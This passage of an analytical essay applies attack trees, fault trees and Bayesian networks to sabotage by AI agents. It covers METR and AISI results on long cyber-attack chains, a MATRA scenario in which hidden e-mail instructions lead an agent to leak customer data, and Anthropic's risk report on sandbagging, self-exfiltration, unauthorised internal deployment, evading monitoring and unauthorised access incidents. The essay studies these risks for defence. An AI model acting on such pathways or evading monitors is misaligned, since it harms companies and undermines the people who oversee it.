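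A graph can also help to choose safeguards. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* shows that finding the smallest set of security measures that stops every attack is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem in mathematics. For the lost-records tree, one such set blocks both ways of deleting the records. For large graphs, the paper offers a faster method that does not always find the smallest set but guarantees a limit on how much larger its answer can be. The paper also calculates an intruder's chance of success at each point in the graph by treating the attack as a series of choices with uncertain results.

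### Updating on evidence

A Bayesian network is a diagram showing which uncertain events depend directly on which others. Each event has a table of its probabilities for every combination of outcomes of the events it depends on. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe how Bobbio and colleagues converted fault trees into such networks to handle dependent failures. A Bayesian attack graph applies the same idea to attacks. An analyst who learns that one step has happened can recalculate the probabilities of the others.

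In the lost-records example, suppose the agent tries all four steps and the company learns what happened to its request for shorter retention:

| Known so far | Careless approver on duty | Clean-up job succeeds | Company loses its records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.152 |
| Retention change succeeded | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Retention change failed | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The approved change triples the probability of losing the records. If the steps were independent, the change would raise the probability only to 0.28, because it would give no information about the approver. These figures apply to an agent that is attempting sabotage. Most real requests to shorten retention are innocent, so a company would also have to consider the base rate of sabotage before suspecting the agent.

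The calculation also works backwards. If the company has already lost its records, the probability that the careless approver was on duty is about 0.97, and the probability that the retention change succeeded is about 0.91. Ruijters and Stoelinga consider this useful for diagnosing faults, and people investigating suspected sabotage could use it to decide which logs to read first.

Attack graphs often contain cycles, in which events depend on one another in a loop, but Bayesian networks cannot. Suppose an agent that controls either the database account or the backup account can take over the other with probability 0.5. It can also gain the database account directly with probability 0.2 and the backup account directly with probability 0.1. The correct probability that it ends up with the database account is 1 − (0.8 × 0.95) = 0.24. If the analyst instead calculates each account's probability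 from the other's and repeats this until the values stop changing, the result is about 0.293. This is too high because it counts access to the database account as a way of gaining that same account.

Deleting one of the two connections would remove the cycle, but also a real route. The analyst can instead give each account a separate node for each moment in time, so that control of the database account on Tuesday depends on control of the backup account on Monday. The network can then also represent the company taking an account back, but it becomes much larger. If attackers never lose what they have gained, the analyst can use a simpler method and leave out any path that returns to a condition the attacker has already achieved.

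### What trees and graphs each do well

A tree is easier to draw and to discuss with people who know the business but not the mathematics. It is also a natural way to list minimal attacks. A graph is better when timing matters, when the company can undo a step, or when one permission opens several routes. Graphs are also easier to keep up to date because programs can generate them from data about a network. But that data doesn't include human causes, such as a careless approver, so somebody has to add those by hand.

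An analyst can use a tree and a graph together. In the lost-records example, the analyst could keep the tree for the overall structure and use a small graph for the branch about backups, where the result depends on expiry dates and audits. The probability from the graph would then become the value of one leaf. This works only if the branch shares no cause with the rest of the tree. Here the careless approver affects both, so the analyst would have to calculate the branch twice, once with the careless approver on duty and once without.

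### Do AI agents fail more often on longer tasks?

An agent that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time would complete a chain of 32 independent steps about 19 percent of the time. Much of the evidence on whether real agents behave like this comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a human needs to complete them.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a simple model fitted METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6 percent of four-hour tasks. This pattern would occur if each task consisted of many independent steps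 and a single failure ruined the attempt. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The model also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50 percent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR's estimates were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the results.

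Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible model, in which the risk of failure can rise or fall during a task. A shape parameter of 1 means the risk is constant, and a lower value means it falls. The parameter was below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Hamilton suggested that humans may be better at correcting their errors. The difference matters for long chains. An agent that succeeds on 50 percent of one-hour tasks would succeed on about 20 percent of four-hour tasks if the parameter were 0.6, and about 31 percent if it were 0.37.

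The result persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-rate hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Neither Ord nor Hamilton was confident about very high or very low success rates. Hamilton's model and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but according to Ord, their estimates of the longest task an agent can complete 99 percent of the time differ by a factor of twenty.

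Ord raised a more basic problem in a 2025 footnote. Suppose the agent gets through each hour of a task with probability 0.9 on the easy half of tasks and 0.1 on the hard half. It completes 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 41 percent of two-hour tasks, since (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41. The hourly risk of failure is constant on every task, but an analyst who saw only these averages would conclude that it falls sharply after the first hour. If the hours were independent, the agent would complete only 25 percent of two-hour tasks (0.5 × 0.5). It does better because the tasks it survives for an hour are mostly easy ones. Difficulty is a common cause of the outcomes in both hours, like the careless approver.

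*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's cannot distinguish between these explanations, however much data goes into them. Repeating the same task can help distinguish them. In the example, the chance that two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 41 percent, the same as the chance that a single two-hour run succeeds. If the risk really fell during a task, the two-hour run would succeed more often than the two one-hour runs would both succeed.

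When Zhao applied this idea to METR's published runs, none of the main analyses showed that the risk falls. The older of two data releases gave some evidence that it rises for that release's five strongest models. The newer release gave mixed results, and the evidence of a rise disappeared for all ten of its strongest models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people. The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are harder for agents in ways that human working time does not capture, the risk can appear to rise even when it does not.

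A company can use a fitted curve to estimate an agent's average success rate on long tasks without settling this dispute, at least for task lengths that the data cover. But the curve is a poor guide to a particular act of sabotage, which may be much easier or harder than the average task of its length.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on longer chains of steps. One test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the chain, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.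 The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

An agent that gets stuck never tries the later steps, but they still count as incomplete. This is partly why the average is as low as 22 out of 32 steps, or 69 percent. It would therefore be wrong to treat 69 percent as the success rate for each step, which would give a one in 160,000 chance of completing all 32.

A fairer check starts from the completion rate. If every step had the same chance of success and the first failure ended the attempt, completing 3 in 10 chains would require a success rate of about 96.3 percent per step. The average attempt would then get through about 18 steps. The actual average was 22, which could mean that failures were concentrated at a few hard steps late in the chain. But with only ten attempts, chance alone would typically move the average by almost four steps, so the result is also compatible with the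 simple product of the steps' success rates.

A direct test would start the agent at each step, with the system as the earlier steps would have left it, and multiply the resulting success rates. If complete runs succeeded less often than this product, the agent would probably be losing track of its plan or carrying earlier mistakes forward. A limited budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, could have the same effect, because an agent that uses most of them early has fewer left for the later steps. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens and found that models kept making progress as the budget grew, so the completion rates also depend on the budget the tester sets.

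AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. In a separate set of single tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest, which AISI estimated would take experts at least eight hours. These results are consistent. A success rate of 98.4 percent per step is enough to explain 6 completions in 10, and a tester could easily mistake that rate for perfect performance. Over 32 steps, raising the success rate per step from 98 to 99.5 percent raises the share of chains completed from 52 to 85 percent.

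Models with similar results on single tasks can also differ on chains. In July, AISI reported that GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on single tasks, but only about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.5 on the longer simulated networks. The gap could come from small differences that single tasks do not reveal, or from a weaker ability to follow a long plan. Either way, a company that tests only the leaves of an attack tree could misjudge which of two models is more dangerous.

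AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, has stronger security than the others, and its designers planted no route for the models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 successes out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, with a median time of 15.4 hours, and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 42.6 hours. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate, though a model with a true rate of 78 percent would still achieve them about one time in twenty. Because the network has no planned route, testers also have no fixed list of steps whose success rates they could multiply.

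The conditions favoured the models in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to incidents. The goal was narrow, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Constantin reports that the models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier simulated networks. It is the clearest sign in these tests that agents can recover from problems, and recovery can greatly raise the chance of completing a long chain. An agent that succeeds at each step with probability 0.8 and never gets a second try would complete 32 steps less than once in a thousand attempts. With one retry per step, it would complete them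 27 percent of the time, and with two retries, 77 percent.

In sabotage, a failed step may also alert someone. AISI did not penalise models for setting off alarms in The Last Ones, so its completion rates show what an agent can do when failed attempts use up only time and tokens. Suppose the same agent can retry without limit, but each failure has a 10 percent chance of leading someone to stop it. It would then complete 32 steps about 45 percent of the time. If that chance were 50 percent, the completion rate would fall to about 2 percent.

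## What do existing risk models of AI agents look like?

AISI's simulated networks show whether a model can complete a long chain of steps, but not how much damage the chain would do at a particular company or which safeguard would prevent it. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) uses attack trees to answer such questions about agents that companies already run. Anthropic assesses the risk from its own Claude models through a set of written claims. An older fault tree deals with a hypothetical superintelligence.

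### How MATRA works

An analyst using MATRA first maps how data moves between the agent, its tools, the company's databases and people outside the company. The map shows which assets need protection and where untrusted material, such as a customer's e-mail, can enter.

In the next stage, the company lists threat sources (people, organisations or accidents) and drops any that have no motive or no way in. It then considers what would happen if each asset were leaked, corrupted or made unavailable, and rates the damage as low, moderate or high.

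Each serious outcome becomes the top of an attack tree. An AND gate joins the attacker's objectives, such as taking control of the agent and getting data out. The techniques that would achieve each objective sit below it, and the leaves are techniques applied at a specific point in the system. The analyst takes the techniques from public catalogues of attacks on AI systems.

The last stage is the calculation. Each leaf gets two ratings. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill that the step requires, so an unskilled attacker gets a high rating for an easy step and a low one for a hard step. The other rating is the chance that the step succeeds despite the existing safeguards. They combine like this:

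| Capability fit | Low chance of success | Moderate chance | High chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

MATRA uses the same rule that gave 0.2 for the lost-records tree. Each objective takes the rating of its most likely leaf, and the scenario takes the rating of its least likely objective. The analyst then scores low, moderate and high as 1, 2 and 3, and multiplies likelihood by impact to get a risk score between 1 and 9.

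### A customer steals other customers' data

Van hamme and colleagues tried the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In their example, a solo developer who runs an online booking platform lets the agent execute commands, query the live customer database and answer support e-mails. They found nine harmful outcomes, eight of them high-impact.

In one scenario, a malicious customer sends a support e-mail with hidden instructions, and the agent follows them. For the attack to succeed, the customer must redirect the agent, and the agent must send other customers' records out of the system. Both steps have a high likelihood in the default configuration, and the impact is high, so the score is 9.

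The developer could run the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access. This closes one way out, but the agent's e-mail and chat tools run outside the sandbox. The score stays at 9 because an OR gate takes the rating of its most likely branch. It falls to 3 when the developer also limits whom the agent can e-mail and removes from its chat messages any links that could carry data, because every way out then has a low likelihood. Redirecting the agent is still as easy as before, since reading e-mails from customers is part of its job.

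Van hamme and colleagues conclude that developers should rely mainly on limiting what an agent can do, because no known filter reliably stops hidden instructions. This strategy is sensible because the AND gate means the attack needs both steps, so a company that cannot prevent one can still stop the attack by preventing the other.

### A mistake with no attacker

In another scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition that the bookings be unpaid. The command therefore also cancels old paid bookings, so customers receive false notices and the payment system attempts refunds. This is the same kind of error as the over-broad clean-up job in the lost-records tree.

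The harm again requires both a faulty command and the ability to change the data. Van hamme and colleagues give the faulty command a moderate likelihood and the change a high one, because the agent has full write access. With a high impact, the score is 6. A read-only database account lowers the score to 3, but would also stop the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings, which the developer wanted it to do. They also suggest having a person confirm each change before it takes effect, which would still let the agent cancel those bookings.

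The score of 6 depends on two choices that have little to do with the agent. Van hamme and colleagues cap the likelihood of a mistake at its inherent probability, which is moderate here. Without the cap, their general table would combine moderate and high into high, for a score of 9. They also give each scenario the highest impact that any threat source could cause. They rate the impact of accidental database corruption as moderate, which would give a score of 4. A company that acts on every score of 6 or more could therefore fix this problem or ignore it, depending on how it interprets the method.

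### What the scores can and cannot show

MATRA is good at finding routes that a safeguard leaves open. The structure of the tree shows that the sandbox does not stop the data theft, and more precise probabilities would not change that. The coarse scale also discourages analysts from claiming precision they have no data to support. A colleague who disagrees with a rating can see which node it belongs to.

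A score of 9 does not mean three times as much risk as a score of 3. A score of 3 can represent a severe but unlikely harm or a minor but likely one, and a company might want to treat these very differently.

The scores also don't reflect partial progress. Suppose there are three routes for getting data out, and each works independently with probability 0.5. If an attacker tries them all, closing one route reduces the chance of success from 0.875 to 0.75, and closing another reduces it to 0.5. The rating stays the same until the developer closes the last route. A constant rating is reasonable for an attacker who gets one attempt and knows which routes remain open, but it understates the sandbox's protection against an attacker who tries every route.

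Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact. They therefore advise companies to look at all feasible attacks as well as the easiest one. They also note that the ratings rest on expert judgement, and that data from attack tests or operating logs could improve that judgement.

### What if the agent is the attacker?

The attackers in the case study are a malicious customer, a competitor and an opportunistic outsider. The model is either a tool they use or the source of an accidental error, and none of the scenarios covers sabotage.

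An analyst could add the agent as a threat source. The data-theft scenario would then no longer need the objective of redirecting the agent, because the agent is already the attacker. The default score would still be 9, since that objective was rated high anyway. With all the controls in place, however, the score would rise from 3 to 6, even if the controls worked just as well against the agent as against the customer. The score was 3 because the customer's limited skill and the controls together made every way out unlikely. A highly capable agent has a high capability fit for every step, and in the table, a high fit and a low chance of success give a moderate likelihood.

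Motive is harder to include. MATRA drops threat sources that have no credible motive before the analyst draws a tree, so the company would first have to decide whether its agent might intend harm. That yes-or-no decision works better for a competitor than for a model that is probably harmless but might not be. Control evaluations avoid the decision by assuming the model has bad intentions, while Anthropic tries to judge how likely it is to have them.

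### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which it published in August, covers the period up to 15 July. It assesses Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. The part on misalignment in high-stakes settings considers a model with extensive access inside an organisation, which it uses to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic describes eight pathways:

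- deliberately doing poor work across a wide range of safety research, known as sandbagging
- undermining particular pieces of safety research
- leaving hidden weaknesses in code that would help future misaligned models
- corrupting the training data of future models
- copying itself out of the company and operating independently
- running inside the company without permission
- undermining research at other AI developers
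- undermining decisions in major governments

The pathways look like alternatives under an OR gate, but in its main argument Anthropic divides the risk by kind of misalignment rather than breaking each pathway into steps. Known misalignment consists of tendencies that Anthropic has already observed. Unknown misalignment could be pervasive, appearing in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in some.

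For each kind, the expected catastrophic harm is the product of three factors: the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm it would cause if nothing stopped it, and the probability that safeguards fail to stop it. Anthropic's numbered claims supply most of these factors:

| Kind of misalignment | Existence and harm | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Exists, but expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
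| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Anthropic adds up the three products. It then argues that pathways missing from its list (Claim 7) and deliberately engineered misalignment (Claim 8) pose little risk. Claim 1, which supports several of the others, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, by which Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it relies on.

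Multiplying the three factors is like calculating an AND gate, since catastrophic harm requires all of them. Adding the products is also sound. Different kinds of misalignment can occur together, so their probabilities overlap, but their expected harms still add up as long as the analyst counts no harm twice. Anthropic also allows for dependence between the factors by placing less confidence in its safeguards against pervasive misalignment than against the other kinds. If "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the safeguards remove little more than half of the risk from pervasive misalignment, so most of the reassurance has to come from the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

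### Combining "likely" with "likely"

The claims express probabilities in words, which are difficult to multiply. For example, one part of Claim 5, about harm that Anthropic could still reverse, relies on four steps, each described as probable: a misaligned model would make several harmful attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, the monitoring would catch at least one, and Anthropic would then prevent the harm. The conclusion drawn from them is that mitigation is likely.

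This argument works only if all four links hold. If each link has an 80 percent probability given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is only 41 percent. At 95 percent each, it is 81 percent. These figures are lower limits on the probability that the safeguards succeed, because they might still succeed in some other way when a link fails. But if "likely" means 80 percent throughout, the four links alone do not support the conclusion.

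In Claim 3, by contrast, Anthropic concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" from four lines of evidence that each support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These are its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the training that the two models received, and an assessment of their behaviour.

Several pieces of weak evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose the probability of pervasive misalignment is 20 percent before looking at the evidence. Suppose also that a misaligned model has a one in three chance of appearing harmless on each of the four counts, and that a harmless model always appears harmless. If all four results are reassuring, the probability of pervasive misalignment falls to about 0.3 percent.

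Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a misaligned model could hide from everything Anthropic does, and so appear harmless on all four counts. The same reassuring results would then reduce the probability only to about 2.7 percent, almost nine times the earlier figure. Covert capability is a common cause here, like the careless approver in the lost-records example. Anthropic explicitly relies on the absence of covert capability when it reasons from earlier models, and its other evidence also depends on being able to notice misbehaviour. An error in Claim 1 would therefore weaken several other claims at once.

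### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's previous *Risk Report* (2026), from February, discussed similar dangers under the heading of sabotage and rated the risk as very low. In a later assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept that rating but added that the risk was higher than for earlier models and that it needed to make faster progress on mitigation. In August it raised the rating to "low".

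Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". This suggests that the change reflected uncertainty more than proof that the models had become much more dangerous. For instance, Anthropic had become less confident in the evidence from deliberately misaligned models after a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident in AISI's testing of Mythos 5.

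On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. The cases are therefore weak evidence that the models intended harm.

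They are more informative about detection. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group of others in which the models also had internet access. It discovered these in August and found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. A broader search of roughly 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, which makes it less likely that Anthropic overlooked other serious cases. Still, the January incident was the kind Anthropic was looking for, and it had gone unnoticed in the company's records for more than six months.

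### METR's review

In October, METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call it relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all of its own conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up the review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

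Those two judgements are compatible, since a reviewer can find an argument badly constructed and still believe its conclusion for other reasons. But the agreement adds little independent evidence about the models. A reader who has only Anthropic's document can check whether its claims support one another, but has to trust Anthropic's account of what the tests found. Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about AI companies, raised a similar condition in a commentary on the August document, *Anthropic Risk Report*, which welcomed the amount of detail on the assumption that Anthropic had not left out the worst. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews because Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators.

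METR (2026) had raised related concerns earlier, in a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It questioned the strength of some of the reasoning and the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, meaning its ability to detect misalignment that is present. The calculation above depends heavily on sensitivity. If a misaligned model had a two in three chance of appearing harmless on each count, rather than one in three, four independent reassuring results would reduce the probability from 20 percent to about 4.7 percent, rather than 0.3 percent.

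### A fault tree for superintelligence

Researchers were drawing trees of AI catastrophe well before companies had agents to assess. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, modelled a scenario in which people build a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself, becomes far more intelligent than humans and gains enough power to dominate the world. The top event is a major global catastrophe that this superintelligence causes. Six conditions must all hold:

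- Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence.
- Someone creates a seed AI.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

An AND gate joins the conditions, and Barrett and Baum break some of them down further. For example, a seed AI could have a new design, copy a human brain or fall into a catch-all category. Barrett and Baum also use influence diagrams, which resemble Bayesian networks with added decisions, to show where people could intervene, such as through review boards for risky research or restrictions built into the AI.

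Barrett and Baum derived the tree's structure from published arguments. They assigned no probabilities because many of the values were too uncertain, but they still saw the tree as a way to find key uncertainties and events worth monitoring. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) then used the model to represent a dispute between experts. A tree suits this well because people who disagree about the overall danger can use it to find which condition they disagree about.

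Anyone adding probabilities to so many conditions would need to be careful. If each of the six had an independent probability of 0.5, the probability of catastrophe would be only 1.6 percent. But experts dispute whether an AI would ever make its own goals safe, and whether anything could deter a superintelligence. If the AI almost certainly would not make its goals safe and almost certainly could not be deterred, and the other four probabilities stayed at 0.5, the figure would be 6.3 percent.

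The conditions also depend on one another. Barrett and Baum point out that an earlier seed AI might improve more slowly and be easier to contain, but would leave people less time to work out how to make it safe. An earlier date would therefore make one condition less likely and another more likely. Estimating containment and safe goals separately would leave out this link, much as estimating the clean-up job and the retention change separately left out the careless approver.

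### Which of these models are attack trees?

| | MATRA | Anthropic's argument | Barrett and Baum's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top event | Harm to a particular asset, such as a leak of customer data | Catastrophic harm through misalignment | Global catastrophe from a superintelligence |
| Attacker | Mainly outsiders, with accidents assessed separately | The AI model | A future superintelligence |
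| Evidence for each step | Expert ratings, system maps and catalogues of known attacks | Tests, experience with earlier models and judgement | Published arguments |
| Rule of combination | Highest at OR gates, lowest at AND gates | Products of three factors, added together | AND and OR gates without probabilities |
| Attack tree? | Yes | No, but parts resemble one | No, it is a fault tree |

MATRA's trees for outside attackers are true attack trees. Its tree for the booking mistake uses the same gates but has no attacker, so it is closer to a fault tree.

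Barrett and Baum's model also has the gates an attack tree needs, and its superintelligence may act on purpose. But most of its conditions are not the attacker's actions. People create the seed AI, and the possibility of superintelligence is a fact about the world, so a tester could not stage these conditions as an agent's actions.

Anthropic's argument considers the right attacker, but its claims are reasons to believe the risk is low, whereas the nodes of an attack tree are ways to cause harm. Each of the eight pathways could become the top of an attack tree, but someone would have to work out the steps below it. The argument also addresses how likely misalignment is, while an attack tree normally assumes it exists.

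None of the three assigns measured probabilities to an agent's steps. SaferAI, a non-profit, has gone further with numerical models of AI-assisted cyber attacks, but the attackers in those models are people misusing AI.

An analyst could combine the approaches by using MATRA's kind of tree with the agent as the attacker and estimating the probability of an attempt separately. In the lost-records tree with independent steps, the company loses its data with probability 0.104 if the agent tries everything. If the agent has a 1 percent chance of ever making such an attempt, sabotage adds about 0.1 percentage points to the company's risk of losing its records. Better backups would reduce the 0.104 figure, while evidence about misalignment would change only the 1 percent estimate.

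## Can a tree cover attacks nobody thought of?

None of the calculations so far can correct for a path the analyst left out. The lost-records tree has no leaf for what happened at GitLab, where an engineer ran a deletion command on the wrong server. If the analyst adds a leaf for such a command, with an invented probability of 0.1, the probability of deletion rises from 0.28 to 0.352, and the probability that the company loses its records rises from 0.104 to 0.130. The earlier total was a fifth too low, even though all four probabilities behind it were correct.

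In a tree built from AND and OR gates, adding another way to reach a node can raise the node's probability but never lower it. More accurate estimates for the listed leaves don't correct any underestimate caused by a missing one. If those estimates were too high, the two errors might cancel out, but the analyst couldn't tell whether they had.

Leaving out a condition under an AND gate has the opposite effect, making the total too high. GitLab, for example, still had a copy that an engineer had made by hand. If such copies are common, permanent loss requires a third condition, that no spare copy exists. Omitting this condition leads the company to take some unnecessary precautions, whereas it takes none against a path missing from the tree.

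The probability of the best single plan is less sensitive to omissions, because a missing path changes it only if that path is more probable than every path on the list. The new command combined with shortened retention has a probability of 0.03, so the best plan's probability stays at 0.06.

### The car that would not start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), which first appeared in 1978, tested whether people notice when a tree is incomplete, using a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment in more detail. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". 93 college students saw this version and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

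Two smaller groups of students saw pruned trees, each with three of the six named branches missing. The psychologists warned them in the instructions that the categories probably did not cover every possibility. Students who allowed for the missing branches would have assigned those branches' share of the failures to "all other problems". The psychologists later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

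| Who saw the pruned tree | Missing branches | "All other problems" in the full tree | In the pruned tree | If people had allowed for the omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first group, the share for "all other problems" should have grown sixfold, but it less than doubled. The students gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could see. For example, they blamed the battery for 43 percent of failures, compared with 26 percent among those who saw the full tree.

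The mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing branches' share to "all other problems", while students who saw the same pruned tree moved only 16 percent. Slovic and colleagues still considered the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. Chance may explain part of the difference between the groups, since only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one. But the difference agrees with *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), which found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust enough.

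In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures to be less likely overall. This result matters more for sabotage than the shares do, because a manager who has to approve an AI agent's permissions may feel safer after seeing a short tree than a long one, even though the company's systems are the same.

### Why the gap is hard to see

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate causes missing from a tree: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that people tend to judge something as likely if examples come to mind easily, and a branch on the page makes its causes easy to recall. Ambiguity means that people may be unsure which category a cause belongs to, and so count a missing cause under a branch they can see. Credibility means that people trust whoever drew the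 tree to have included everything important.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* gives another explanation, that people start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. "All other problems" therefore starts at about 14 percent when there are seven categories and 25 percent when there are four, regardless of what the missing branches contained. The paper reports five studies. The bias was smaller among people who knew the subject well, but it also affected leading experts in decision analysis.

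One remedy is to ask people for more causes before they estimate anything. Dubé-Rioux and Russo examined this in 1988, in work that also extended the car experiment to managers. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who had to list many reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to list only a few. They found the longer task harder and seem to have concluded from this that few other causes existed. This mainly affected people who knew little about the subject, while more knowledgeable people relied on the causes they had recalled. A company that asks its staff for twenty more ways to lose the records should therefore study the answers and ignore how hard the staff found the task.

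These experiments apply only partly to sabotage. They measured how people divide up blame when they read someone else's tree, which is close to the position of a manager or reviewer, but not how many paths a specialist finds in weeks of searching. The students and mechanics also had years of experience with cars, and the psychologists had a full tree to compare their answers with. Nobody has a full tree of sabotage by AI agents or much experience of it. Specialists in this field have less knowledge to protect them from the bias than the mechanics had, so it would be optimistic to expect them to do better.

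### Borrowing branches from catalogues

An analyst can check a tree for missing branches by comparing it with a catalogue of known attacks. The best known catalogue, ATT&CK, lists techniques that attackers have used in real incidents and groups them under broader tactics. This check takes little effort and helps the analyst avoid missing attacks that other people already know about. But these catalogues include a technique only after someone has observed it, and few cases of sabotage by AI agents have been observed outside tests.

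Accident research can supply more general prompts. Slovic and colleagues list ways in which experts overlook paths to disaster, such as ignoring human error or failing to see how a system works as a whole. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, for example, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. The list also includes failing to anticipate how people respond to safety measures. Levees encourage people to build on land that still floods occasionally. An analyst working on the lost-records tree could ask whether nightly backups have made the staff less careful about deletions.

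A catalogue can also show which attacks lack public tests. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts attacks on language models into a grid of 24 cells by target and technique, then compares the grid with six public benchmarks (standard collections of tests). At least 18 cells had no standardized test, though companies may test some of them privately. This comparison cannot reveal an attack that has no cell in the grid.

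### Deriving a tree from the work itself

A different approach starts from the work the insider does. In *Insider Threat Identification by Process Analysis* (2014), Bishop, Conboy and colleagues studied how election officials in Yolo County, California, count votes. They interviewed the officials, watched elections, read training materials and wrote a formal model of the process, which they revised with the officials until it was detailed enough. The model records the order of the steps, what each one uses and produces, and who may carry it out.

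A program then generated a fault tree for the outcome that officials report the wrong final totals. It found 12 minimal cut sets, including these:

- A recount produces the wrong result.
- A rescan of the ballots produces a wrong tally, and the random audit reports no discrepancy.
- The original scan produces a wrong tally, the comparison with the precinct's cover sheet reports no mismatch, and the random audit reports no discrepancy.

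A recount can therefore corrupt the result on its own. The rescan can do so only if the audit also fails, but in the model, the same official could carry out both the rescan and the audit. Bishop and colleagues suggest a rule against this, which would force a dishonest official to find an accomplice or risk being caught by the audit.

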